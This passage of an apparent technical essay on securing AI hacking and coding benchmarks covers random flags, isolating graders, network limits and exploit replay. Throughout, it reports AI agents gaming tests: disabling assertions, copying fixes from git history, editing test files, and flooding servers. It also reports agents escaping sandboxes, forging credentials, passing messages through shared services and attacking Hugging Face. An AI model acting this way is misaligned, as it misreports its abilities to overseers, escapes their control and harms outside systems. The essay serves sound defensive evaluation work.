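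For challenges that create their flags at run time, Zhuo and colleagues re-seed the container before each attempt, so every attempt has a unique flag. This stops a model from reusing a flag it has already seen, but the model might still compute the new one if the seed is predictable enough.

The test of Mako, a web-hacking agent from the security company LaunchSafe, comes closest to the random design. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) tests the agent on 104 practice web applications published by another company, XBOW. Each application takes its flag from a build setting, which Narisetty and Kore's test software fills with 128 random bits for each build. They report that Mako captured all 104 flags and that the probability of a false pass is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

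That bound is for one blind guess, but the chance of success would still be tiny after a billion guesses, so Narisetty and Kore are right that remembered or invented flags can't explain their results. The bound doesn't cover a flag that the application gives away by accident, or one that the agent reaches through a different weakness from the one under test, and making flags more random wouldn't prevent either. New flags also don't make a familiar application an unseen target. LaunchSafe built or improved about 50 of Mako's tools against these same applications during the campaign, and Narisetty and Kore accept that the result doesn't show how a fixed model would do on targets it has never seen.

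### A specification for flags

A designer starting from nothing could adopt these rules:

1. Draw a new flag for every run from a cryptographic random number generator. Use at least 128 bits, written as 32 lower-case hexadecimal characters inside a fixed wrapper such as FLAG{...}.
2. Write the flag to two places only, the protected location in the target and the grader's record. Store the task, the run number and the version of the target beside it.
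3. If the agent can reset its target, keep the same flag until the run ends. Otherwise an agent may capture a genuine flag and fail because the target has since restarted.
4. If the flags must be derived, use HMAC with SHA-256 and a separate random 256-bit key for each task. Put an unambiguous separator between the fields, and never send the key to the target or to the agent's workspace.
5. Supply no default key. If the key is missing, the software should stop with an error.
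6. Ignore spaces around a submission and accept it with or without the wrapper. Beyond that, require an exact match.
7. Accept about ten submissions per run, and record all of them.
8. Compare every wrong submission with the flags issued to other runs, and report any match to a person.

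## Keeping answers and grading code out of the agent's reach

An agent that can't compute a random 128-bit flag can still read it if the evaluator has left a copy where the agent works. It can also find a published solution or interfere with the grader. Hamin and Edelman sort these failures into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing what the evaluator wanted to test.

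An evaluator fixes solution contamination by removing information from the agent's environment, and fixes grader gaming by rewriting the grader or moving it elsewhere. Solution contamination also differs from training contamination, in which a model has seen the answers before the test begins. It happens when the model looks up the answers during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark that came out long after the model's training ended.

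### Cheating in CAISI's logs

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs from Cybench and two other benchmarks for both kinds of cheating. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real past bugs in open-source software, and tests check whether the fix works. In CVE-Bench, they must exploit a known vulnerability and prove it by causing a particular effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server unresponsive. The analysis covered 15 tasks from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench.

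| Benchmark | Category | What the agent did | Models that succeeded | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Found a flag or walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Read a newer version of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
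| CVE-Bench | Grader gaming | Caused the effect without the intended exploit, for example by overloading the server | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o | 4.8% |

The percentages pool all the models, which hides differences between them. Five models attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once each, so o4-mini's five false passes are 0.2% of the logs but 1.0% of its own runs, and could have raised its score by one percentage point. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had no such passes. CAISI's *Background* notes that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions.

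In one of o4-mini's cases, a bug was making an assertion (a built-in check that stops a program when something is wrong) fail. The bug report suggested removing duplicate entries, but o4-mini disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed. On CVE-Bench, several models bypassed the same few tasks, so those tasks were probably flawed.

CAISI also saw strategies that never worked. Some models edited their local copy of a server's source code to make it easier to attack, presumably hoping to change the real server, which ran elsewhere. Five models edited SWE-bench's test files, but the evaluation software restored the originals before grading. Both attempts failed because the evaluator kept a separate copy of the code that decided the result.

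### Where answers leak

Evaluators build containers from images, which store the setup as a stack of layers. If one step copies the flag into the image and a later step deletes it, the file disappears from view but its contents stay in the earlier layer. The flag can also appear in the build file, which lists the setup steps, or in the record of build settings. This is harmless while only the evaluator has the image, but it can expose the flag if she publishes the image or builds both the agent's workspace and the target from it. Adding the flag when the target starts is safer.

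Environment variables are named settings that a program normally passes on to every program it starts. If the evaluation software keeps its flag key in one of these variables and launches the agent's command line, the command line inherits the key. The software should start the agent with an empty set of variables and add only those the task needs.

The worst leak on coding benchmarks has been repository history. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps old versions of a project. A benchmark designer who rewinds a project to just before its developers fixed a bug may leave the later versions, including the fix, in the repository. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history, and without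 them it would have scored about 61%.

Agents with internet access can find the same fixes online. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) cite an audit by the code editor company Cursor of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs. Cursor put lookups of the original project's fix at 57% and searches of the Git history at 9%. According to CAISI, models' performance fell by about 15% when the data company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks Scale AI was running.

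An agent can also get an answer from another run. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got into an application that was running CyberGym for a customer of Modal, a cloud company. It searched there for a solution left by an earlier agent but found nothing useful. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left open a connection that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

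Even a tool that the agent needs for its task can expose the answer. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and comparing the outputs. A flaw in the setup also let the agent write files where the original was stored. The agent used this access to get the original and copy it exactly, and the training process rewarded the copy as a correct answer.

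### Benchmarks that agents can pass without doing the task

Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack to find such weaknesses before a model does. A coding agent reads the benchmark's code, lists the design flaws and builds an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving anything. The exploit has to start the benchmark normally and use only information and actions available to a model during a run. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws in all.

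Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Two design errors did the most damage: running the agent and the grader in the same environment, and accepting results that the agent's code can influence. SWE-bench Verified has the second flaw. Its software applies the agent's changes inside a container, runs the tests there and accepts the results. It restores the test files on its list before running the tests, but leaves other files that the agent has added, and these can affect the results. Restoring the tests defeated every model in CAISI's logs that edited them, because those models hadn't tried anything better, but it didn't defeat BenchJack.

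BenchJack could read the grading code, so its results are close to a worst case. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received only the task instructions and a prompt to look for shortcuts. They found a way to cheat on 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks (22%). A model judge separated the cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand. Luo and colleagues cite another audit in which 16% of 1,968 tasks were open to cheating from the task description alone.

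Hiding the grader's code therefore seems to help, but evaluators shouldn't rely on it. The July agents got online and read ExploitGym's paper and public code, which gave them much of the information that BenchJack starts with.

In all three audits, the attackers were trying to cheat. To learn what agents do in ordinary evaluations, Luo and colleagues at Scale AI used model judges to examine 3,810 passing runs. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had deliberately exploited the test or misrepresented its work in a way that bore on its grade. Two of the authors labelled 39 cases and agreed with each other on 31, and the judges reached the same verdict on all 31.

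The highest rates were on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real software problems. On 49 tasks that both models passed, the share with at least one violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell in both model families, to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

That fall may not mean that the newest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues didn't standardise access to the network or the Git history, so these models may have had fewer chances to cheat. A model that stops copying an answer may also fail the task, which removes that task from the count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. But losing those tasks explains only a small part of the fall, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that both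 models passed.

### Separating the agent, the target and the grader

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, describe a benchmark of 72 vulnerabilities in AI software that keeps these roles apart. The attacking agent works in one container and the target runs in another. A checking program outside the agent's control reads the target's protected state when it needs to. The agent can carry out an attack but can't declare it a success. Applied to a capture-the-flag task, the plan looks like this:

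| | Agent's workspace | Target | Grader's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the flag for this run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holds the seed, if there is one | No | No | Yes |
| Agent can run commands there | Yes | Only after breaking in | No |
| Can record a verdict | No | No | Yes |

If the grader and the seed are on a separate machine, an agent that takes over its whole workspace still can't rewrite the grading code or read the seed. This requires an extra machine and makes the setup slightly slower. A separate container on the same machine is cheaper but less secure, because containers share the core of the operating system, and a flaw in that core can expose all of them. On 9 July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines their sandboxes ran on.

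The grader should receive only the submission from the agent. It should limit the submission's length, treat it as plain text and never run it. Wang, Li and colleagues found that two of the ten benchmarks they examined, NetArena and AgentBench, had graders that an attacker could take over through the data the graders received. This rule is easy to follow with flags, but a coding benchmark has to run the agent's code, so it needs a disposable machine for each submission. An evaluator who wants to judge the agent's method must also give the grader the transcript, and protect it from the agent.

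When a task requires an effect on the target instead of a flag, the grader should inspect the target directly, since an agent could fake a report from its own workspace. The grader needs a private connection to the target, and the evaluator must secure that connection against an agent that has broken in. Inspecting the target also doesn't reveal what caused the effect. For example, GPT-4o passed a CVE-Bench task by flooding the server.

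The safest way to run hidden tests is to start a fresh container, copy in only the files the agent was supposed to change, and add the tests from the grader's own storage. This takes more computing time than restoring a list of test files. It can also break a legitimate solution that depends on a new configuration file, so the instructions should state which files the grader will keep.

### Networks, credentials and grader errors

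An allow-list limits the agent to network destinations the evaluator has approved. It keeps agents away from published answers and other people's computers, but it can easily be too permissive. CAISI left the internet on during SWE-bench runs so that agents could install software, which also let o3 install a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix and read the solution there. Allowing only the package site wouldn't have prevented that, so the list has to specify versions as well. Installing everything in advance and switching the network off is simpler, but it makes the images larger and agents can't fetch a tool they turn out to need.

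The evaluator has to remove the agent's access to every copy of the answer or hidden test, and blocking individual addresses is a poor substitute. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, the agent had to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had found the published description in different online repositories, so the repair had to cut off outside access altogether. In another task, a repair removed the answer from the Git history, and the recorded cheat no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

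Runs should not share any service that agents can write to, because one agent can leave answers there for the next. The July agents, for example, exchanged messages through a shared package server. The evaluator can make the service read-only or give each run its own copy, though separate copies take up storage and slow the start of each run. A read-only service must also block the creation of new folders, since folder names can carry messages.

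Each run also needs its own credentials, which should stop working when the run ends. At OpenAI, many runs shared one credential for the package server by design, and in July agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a model in a separate test found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Anyone with the signing key can issue new credentials, so expiry dates alone don't prevent this. The evaluator has to keep the key away from machines that agents can reach and replace it after any break-in. The evaluator also has to run a service that issues credentials and renews them during runs that last for days.

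If the grader crashes or loses its connection to the target, the run should not count as a pass. Otherwise an agent could pass by breaking the grader. An honest agent may lose a solve this way, so the evaluator should store the submission and grade it again rather than leave the run out of the results. If an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks and the grader crashes on 30 of the others, its score is 20% when every task counts but 29% when the crashed runs are dropped. An agent could therefore raise its score by crashing the grader whenever it was stuck.

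### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

On 26 August, OpenAI published the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside its technical report. The post mentions the computed flags, which the report does not, and says the method was easy to find from the benchmark's public code. It also confirms that OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so many agents had kept attacking Hugging Face for days when this could not raise their scores.

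Agents in OpenAI's test environment could reach the internet by exploiting flaws in the package server, although OpenAI's first account of the incident called the environment "highly isolated". Each run had its own container, and agents could use the network only to install packages, but the package server had access to the internet.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, which are harder to break out of than containers. Two independent sets of network controls surround them, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though tasks that need web access can use a controlled cache. The company says it is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can use. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluation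 of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These changes address the right failures, especially the indirect route through the package server. Some were unfinished in August, including continuous automated attacks on the environment and a tool for stopping evaluations quickly. OpenAI also said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task. But neither document announces a new flag scheme for ExploitGym or says that OpenAI has switched on the benchmark's check of the method.

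There is little published evidence that the changes work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also found that models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the same incident was an easy test. Neither result shows whether an agent could escape from the new sandboxes.

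OpenAI had also tested its old sandbox, yet an agent reached the public internet less than two days after the rebuilt package server came online in July. Published results from an outside team that tried to break out of the new environment would be more convincing, but neither document reports such a test.

### Does isolation make the tasks unrealistic?

Real attackers search the web, install tools and reuse published exploits, so an agent that can do none of this may appear less dangerous than it is. Isolation makes some tasks harder. When Luo and colleagues cut off outside access in the robot task, Fable 5 passed once in three attempts, and the other models failed every time. Fable 5 couldn't install a library for handling 3D files, so it wrote its own code to read them.

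The objection is weakest when isolation removes something a real worker wouldn't have. A programmer can't look up the fix for a new bug, because nobody has written it yet. Leaving that fix in the repository makes the task less realistic, as CAISI argues. Removing it can also leave ordinary tools usable. Superconductor, a company that benchmarks coding agents, deletes everything after the starting point from the Git history and blocks direct web access. Its agents can still read the earlier history and use Git to record their own changes.

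The objection is stronger for known vulnerabilities, because a real attacker could well find a published exploit. But if the agent uses a published exploit, a pass shows only that it can find and use one, not that it can write one. An evaluator who wants to measure both abilities could run each task twice, once offline and once with a saved collection of web pages, and report the scores separately. A saved collection also gives every model the same information, while the live web keeps changing.

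Live access can also affect people outside the test. OpenAI describes an evaluation by AISI in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held material for attacking a known vulnerability. The attempt failed, and AISI considered it unsanctioned and unnecessary for the task.

Isolation can backfire if a task still depends on the network. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, but blocked the agent's internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. After a long search for another solution, the agent tried to compromise the package server to reach the files. Before cutting off the network, evaluators should have someone solve the task under the same restrictions.

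## Checking the result, checking the method, and re-running the exploit

An evaluator with random flags and a well-isolated grader still has to decide what a pass should establish. In the library task, she needs a separate check for each claim she might want to make: that the agent broke into the catalogue server, that it did so through the faulty search box, or that it now has an exploit that would work again.

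### Matching the check to the claim

If the claim is only that the agent broke in, comparing flags is usually enough, provided the flag is unpredictable and sits behind the right barrier. The barrier determines what kind of break-in the flag demonstrates. Liu and colleagues put PACEbench's flags in locations such as a database entry or a file, so an agent may only need to read data to get one. To get an ExploitGym flag, the agent has to run its own code with privileges it shouldn't have.

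To claim that the agent used a particular vulnerability, the evaluator has to show that exploiting it produced the flag. A person or a model judge can read the transcript, or the grader can run the exploit on a patched build, a version of the target with that vulnerability fixed.

An evaluator has to re-run the agent's exploit before claiming that it works. An agent may attack its target hundreds of times and get the flag on one lucky attempt, which doesn't prove that anyone could repeat the attack.

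She can also replace the single pass with a series of smaller ones. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 flags, from running the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker chooses. On 41 known bugs, the public models of May 2026 routinely reached the faulty code and crashed the program, but they couldn't reliably build what they needed to escape V8's internal sandbox. Those runs would have failed under a single flag at the end and passed under a test that only checked for a crash.

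The table compares the three checks, including how well each resists the five ways a pass can mislead. It assumes the grader runs on its own machine.

| | Flag check | Process-based check | Replay check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports best | The agent broke in | The agent used the assigned vulnerability | The agent has a working exploit |
| Cost | Almost nothing | A model or person reads a long transcript | A fresh target for every replay, but no model calls |
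| Main false passes | Any correct flag, however the agent got it | Misread or forged transcripts | Exploits of the wrong bug |
| Main false failures | Formatting errors in the submission | Honest runs that the judge misreads | Exploits that work only some of the time |
| Flag recovery | No protection if the flag is predictable | Good if the transcript shows the calculation | Good if the new flag is random |
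| Answer found elsewhere | No protection | Good if the transcript shows the lookup | Stops a copied flag, but not a copied exploit |
| Unintended route | No protection | Good | None, unless the grader also tries a patched build |
| Grader tampering | Small risk, since the grader handles one short string | Larger, since the judge reads text the agent wrote | Larger, since the grader has to run the agent's code |
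| Falsified record | Not affected | Weak | Not affected |

### Flags and successes in ExploitGym

ExploitGym's published results show how much a score depends on what is being claimed. Wang and colleagues switched off the usual security defences in the runs below. A run counts as a success if it captured the flag and also passed their judge's check for the assigned vulnerability.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes as a share of flags |
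|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The choice of measure affects comparisons between models as well as their totals. Mythos Preview is 8% ahead of GPT-5.5 on flags but 31% ahead on successes. GLM-5.1 beats Opus 4.7 on flags but trails it on successes.

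Altogether the seven models captured 575 flags and had 369 successes, so 206 flags didn't count. These mostly came from real break-ins through a flaw other than the one the task specified, rather than from cheating. That was the recurring explanation in the transcripts that Wang and colleagues inspected by hand. They don't say how many of the 206 it accounts for, so a few recovered flags could be among them.

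The judge's verdict only covers whether the agent used the assigned vulnerability, so a flag recovered without a break-in and a skillful attack through a different bug both get a "no". An evaluator can separate these cases by having the judge choose among three answers: the agent used the assigned bug, it broke in by another route, or the transcript shows no break-in.

### Should an exploit of a different bug count?

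The best reason to count these runs is that a real attacker doesn't care which bug works. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model can break into this kind of software, and a score that leaves out 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags probably understates that ability.

Under the strict rule, an agent can also do the harder piece of work and get no credit. One ExploitGym task involves open62541, a library that industrial machines use to communicate. The assigned bug makes the program fail to allocate memory, which crashes it but gives an attacker nothing useful. An agent recognised this, found a separate arithmetic error, and used that to take control. The judge correctly reported that the exploit did not use the assigned bug, so the run did not count as a success.

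Wang and colleagues want to compare agents under controlled conditions and to measure how dangerous a particular flaw is. If two agents get into the same program through different bugs, their passes may reflect very different levels of skill.

A flag count can also count the same exploit many times. ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from only 161 projects, and all 185 browser tasks target V8. If several versions share a flaw, one exploit could therefore work on several targets, and each would count as a separate success. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a benchmark of Android apps, where three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 runs in which an agent's attack worked. Some repetition was inevitable because five agents attacked every app several times.

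An evaluator should credit exploits of other bugs when measuring how dangerous a model is, but not when measuring how dangerous a particular bug is. Before crediting them, the evaluator should check that a break-in took place, and should also report how many distinct bugs the model used. Publishing both counts takes no extra work, and readers who saw only the flag count would have missed much of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

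### CyberBinGym's crash test, flag and audit

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores finding a bug and exploiting it separately. When a software company releases a security update, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then attack people who haven't installed it. CyberBinGym tests whether agents can do this. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent gets two compiled versions of a real program, one from before a fix and one from after, without the source code or a description of the bug.

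The agent submits an input meant to trigger the bug. The grader runs it on hidden copies of the vulnerable and patched versions, which contain extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. To pass, the input must crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one. This differential test rejects inputs that would crash the program with or without the fix.

For the exploitation score, the agent attacks a copy of the vulnerable program in a separate container. Each copy has a new random flag in a file that only the administrator account, root, can read, while the program runs under an ordinary account. An agent that gains the ability to run commands can use a helper program to read the flag. If the submitted flag matches, a person reads the transcript to confirm that the agent got it by exploiting the program.

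| Agent | Passed the crash test | Exploited the target |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The audit rejects a flag if the agent reached it directly through the test environment or by using a feature of the target that already runs commands. Some programs have such a feature for legitimate purposes, and using it requires no memory bug. Wijayadi and colleagues don't report how many flags the audit rejected, so it's unclear how much a simple string comparison would have inflated the scores.

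ExploitGym dealt with built-in commands in advance by excluding programs that already let an untrusted user run commands and by removing the file-reading and command-running functions from the V8 shell. Prevention is better where possible, because it keeps an agent from wasting hours on an attack that an auditor will later disqualify. But a designer can easily miss a feature in a large program, so the audit is still useful.

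The exploitation score also counts attacks that use bugs the update didn't fix. Wijayadi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 read the 26 successful runs to see how the agents had used the patched version. In four of them, the agent decided the bug it had found by comparing the versions was too weak and looked for a different one. Under ExploitGym's rules, such runs would have counted as flags but not as successes.

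The crash test has a related weakness. Wijayadi and colleagues describe a pass as recovering "the target vulnerability", but they concede in an appendix that the test checks how the program exits, not which bug made it fail. The two versions often differ by much more than one fix. The median task has 1,003 changed lines of source code across about 30 files, so a crash that occurs only in the older version could come from any bug those changes removed. The 88% is better read as the share of tasks on which Codex found some crash that the newer version prevents.

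An agent can also exploit a target but fail the easier test of submitting a valid crash input. Codex did this on two of the 20 tasks it exploited. A grader that required a valid crash before checking the flag would have rejected those two real exploits.

### How a replay check works

In a replay check, the agent has to hand in the exploit itself. The grader then takes these steps:

1. It saves the exploit when the agent submits it and records a hash of the file, so that nobody can change it later.
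2. It ends the agent's run and discards the agent's workspace.
3. It starts a fresh copy of the target, with the same version and settings but a new random flag.
4. It runs the exploit on a disposable machine that can reach only that target.
5. It compares the exploit's output with the new flag.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 with another new flag each time, and counts the passes.

An exploit that simply prints the flag the agent recovered during its own run will fail every replay, because that flag is no longer valid. Forging the transcript doesn't help either, since the grader never reads it.

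This protection disappears if the new flag is predictable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents knew both ExploitGym's flags and a formula for them. Such an agent could put the formula in its "exploit", which might then produce the right answer on every fresh target. Replay therefore needs random flags, or at least flags whose key the agent has never been able to obtain. Evaluators who use replay still need to repair a weak flag scheme.

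Google's hacking programmes use several parts of this design. In Google's kernelCTF, which pays researchers for breaking into the Linux kernel, a researcher captures a flag from a live machine and later supplies the exploit, which an automated system runs repeatedly. If developers haven't yet fixed the bug, the researcher first submits only the flag and a hash of the exploit. The hash commits the researcher to one exact file without revealing how the exploit works. Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*, which covers a related programme, describes flags that contain the time and a code computed with a secret key. Google replaces these flags frequently, so it can easily recognise an old one.

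MobileCybench grades agents only by re-running their exploits. The agent has two hours to study an Android app and submits one exploit, either a malicious app or a script that attacks from another machine. The grader runs it against a clean emulated phone and a clean server, then checks whether the attack broke any of the app's security rules. For example, no other app should be able to change the location that the home-automation app Home Assistant reports to its server, because the server may unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. One check reads the recorded location after the attack and reports a violation if it has changed.

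Zhang and colleagues wrote 495 such checks for 13 apps, spending about 30 hours on each app. An agent found a previously unreported way to change Home Assistant's location, and the check caught it because it tests for the effect rather than for a known bug. The checks accept only evidence from the state of the phone or server, never anything the exploit prints. To test for false positives, Zhang and colleagues also replayed a do-nothing exploit in all 25 combinations of app and attack type, and it triggered none of the checks.

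That rule about printed evidence is worth copying. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes exploits for web applications, and two of its example scripts show why. One reports success if the server's reply contains the first few characters of a flag. The other returns "true" for any reply it doesn't recognise. Neither does harm in Ulysses, because a separate program decides whether the attack worked, but a grader that relied on the script's own report would pass almost anything.

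That separate program, which Oke and colleagues call the effect oracle, holds random secrets that it has planted in the target. It runs on the target's side of the network and returns only whether the agent's evidence matches. For attacks that make the target connect back to the attacker, the oracle listens on an address that the agent's machine can't reach, so the connection has to come from the target. Once the oracle confirms an attack, an agent writes a standalone script, which Oke and colleagues run on the target again. They don't say whether they plant new secrets first. If they don't, a script could pass by repeating a stored answer, although they also inspected every script by hand.

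Ulysses produced confirmed exploits for 10 of 25 real web vulnerabilities when given the public description of the bug, and for 4 when given only the source code and the running application. Oke and colleagues also let the agents judge their own exploits on a set of artificial test cases. Only 42% of the full system's claimed exploits were real, and only 19% of a simpler agent's. They put the oracle's precision at 100% "by construction", which they assumed rather than measured. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to accept an agent's own claim that its exploit worked.

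### Exploits that work only some of the time

A genuine exploit can fail on replay. Many attacks on the Linux kernel require the attacker to predict where the system has placed certain objects in memory. *Playing for K(H)eaps*, a study of these attacks, explains that the memory allocator and task scheduler affect this layout in complex ways, so it often differs from the attacker's prediction. Other exploits depend on two events happening in the right order within a very short time.

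Suppose an exploit works with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it works at least once in *n* replays is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An exploit that works 30% of the time will fail a single replay 70% of the time. With ten replays, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Passes a single replay | Passes at least one of ten | Replays needed for a 95% chance of one pass |
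|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 299 |

The last row matters because an agent that can reset its target may well capture a flag with an exploit that works only 1% of the time. With 299 attempts, it would have a 95% chance. Ten replays would then reject the exploit about 90% of the time. That rejection is a false failure if the evaluator is testing whether the agent broke in, but reasonable if she is testing whether it has a working exploit. She should tell agents in advance which one she is testing, because an agent that has to produce a dependable exploit should spend its remaining time improving it.

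Accepting one pass in ten replays is safe with random flags, because a wrong exploit has almost no chance of producing the right 128-bit string even in ten tries. It is less safe when the grader checks for an effect. If a target crashes by itself in 1% of replays and the grader counts a crash as success, a useless exploit will pass at least one of ten replays almost 10% of the time. In that case, the evaluator should replay a dummy exploit the same number of times and compare the results.

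Evaluators who want to measure an exploit's reliability need more than ten replays. Google pays a $10,000 bonus if a kernelCTF exploit steals the flag in 90% of runs, and on one heavily defended version of the kernel it accepts only exploits that work at least 70% of the time. If an exploit had to succeed in at least nine of ten replays, one that works 90% of the time would fail the test about 26% of the time, and one that works 80% of the time would pass it about 38% of the time. Google's rules allow for this by permitting a reasonable number of further runs.

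The formula assumes that failures are independent, which isn't always true. An exploit that hard-codes the original target's network address will fail on every fresh copy, however many times the grader runs it. Other exploits need a long time because they retry internally. One of Codex's exploits in CyberBinGym opened repeated connections until the target's memory happened to have a suitable layout. A grader that stopped it after the first connection would usually have recorded a failure. The instructions should therefore specify how the exploit will receive the target's address, how long it may run and which software will be available.

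Replay also tests the exploit only under the settings the evaluator chose, so an exploit that works ten times out of ten with the defences off may never work against the program as people normally run it. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences back on and had the agents retry the tasks they had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120.

### Finding out which bug the exploit used

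A successful replay doesn't show which vulnerability the exploit used. Oke and colleagues call their oracle "mechanism blind" because any vulnerability with the same visible effect would satisfy it. When Ulysses is supposed to exploit a particular bug, they add a filter that compares the attacking request with the bug's known characteristics: the page it affects, the form of the malicious input and whether the attacker has to log in. This takes less work than reading a transcript, but the designer has to know in advance what a proper attack looks like, and an unusual attack on the right bug could fail the filter.

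The alternative is to replay the exploit on a patched build as well.

| Vulnerable build | Patched build | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The exploit depends on something the patch changed, probably the assigned bug |
| Works | Works | The exploit uses a different bug, or the patch is incomplete |
| Fails | Fails | The exploit is unreliable or badly packaged, or the agent never had one |
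| Fails | Works | Something is wrong with the test |

Zhang and colleagues used this method to sort MobileCybench's results. They took the exploits from the 124 successful runs, replayed them on vulnerable and patched versions of the apps, and traced them to 19 distinct vulnerabilities. This sorting didn't affect whether a run passed. Because they had saved the exploits, they could repeat the analysis whenever they learned of another bug, without paying for new agent runs.

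One failure on the patched build means little if the exploit is unreliable. An exploit that works 30% of the time and that the patch doesn't affect will still fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but it will fail ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The evaluator should therefore run the exploit as many times on the patched build as on the vulnerable one.

Memory exploits raise a further difficulty because many depend on the exact position of code and data in the compiled program. Almost any change to the source can move these, so an exploit may fail on the patched build even though the bug it uses is still there. This is worse when the builds are months of development apart, as in many of CyberBinGym's tasks. A better patched build adds only the fix to the vulnerable version and uses the same compiler and settings. The evaluator can also make a third build with a harmless, unrelated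 change of about the same size. If the exploit fails on that one too, its failure on the patched build shows nothing about the bug, and someone will have to read the exploit. This is less of a problem for MobileCybench's apps, since attacks such as sending a false location don't depend on positions in memory.

### Combining the checks

Most runs on a hard benchmark capture no flag, so an evaluator interested only in complete break-ins can compare flags first and save the expensive checks for the runs that pass. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym. Replaying each exploit ten times on each of two builds would mean 4,200 replays, or 350 machine-hours at five minutes each. That would add about a third to the roughly 1,045 hours the original runs took, without adding to the model cost of about $31,000, which is based on an estimated $34.55 per task. Preparing the patched builds would probably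 cost more than the replays, although ExploitGym already has a patch for each task.

A process-based check is most useful when the other checks give ambiguous results. If an exploit works on both builds, a judge can find out which bug it used. If the agent submitted a correct flag but its exploit never works again, the agent may have succeeded once by luck or may have recovered the flag, and only the record of the run can show which. Wijayadi and colleagues keep their agents' exploits as well as their transcripts, so they could still replay the 26 exploits that passed their audit, but they don't report doing so. Agents that must submit a replayable exploit need to be told so at the start, because someone who has broken in by hand, one command at a time, may need hours more to turn those commands into a script.

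## Judging the method from a transcript

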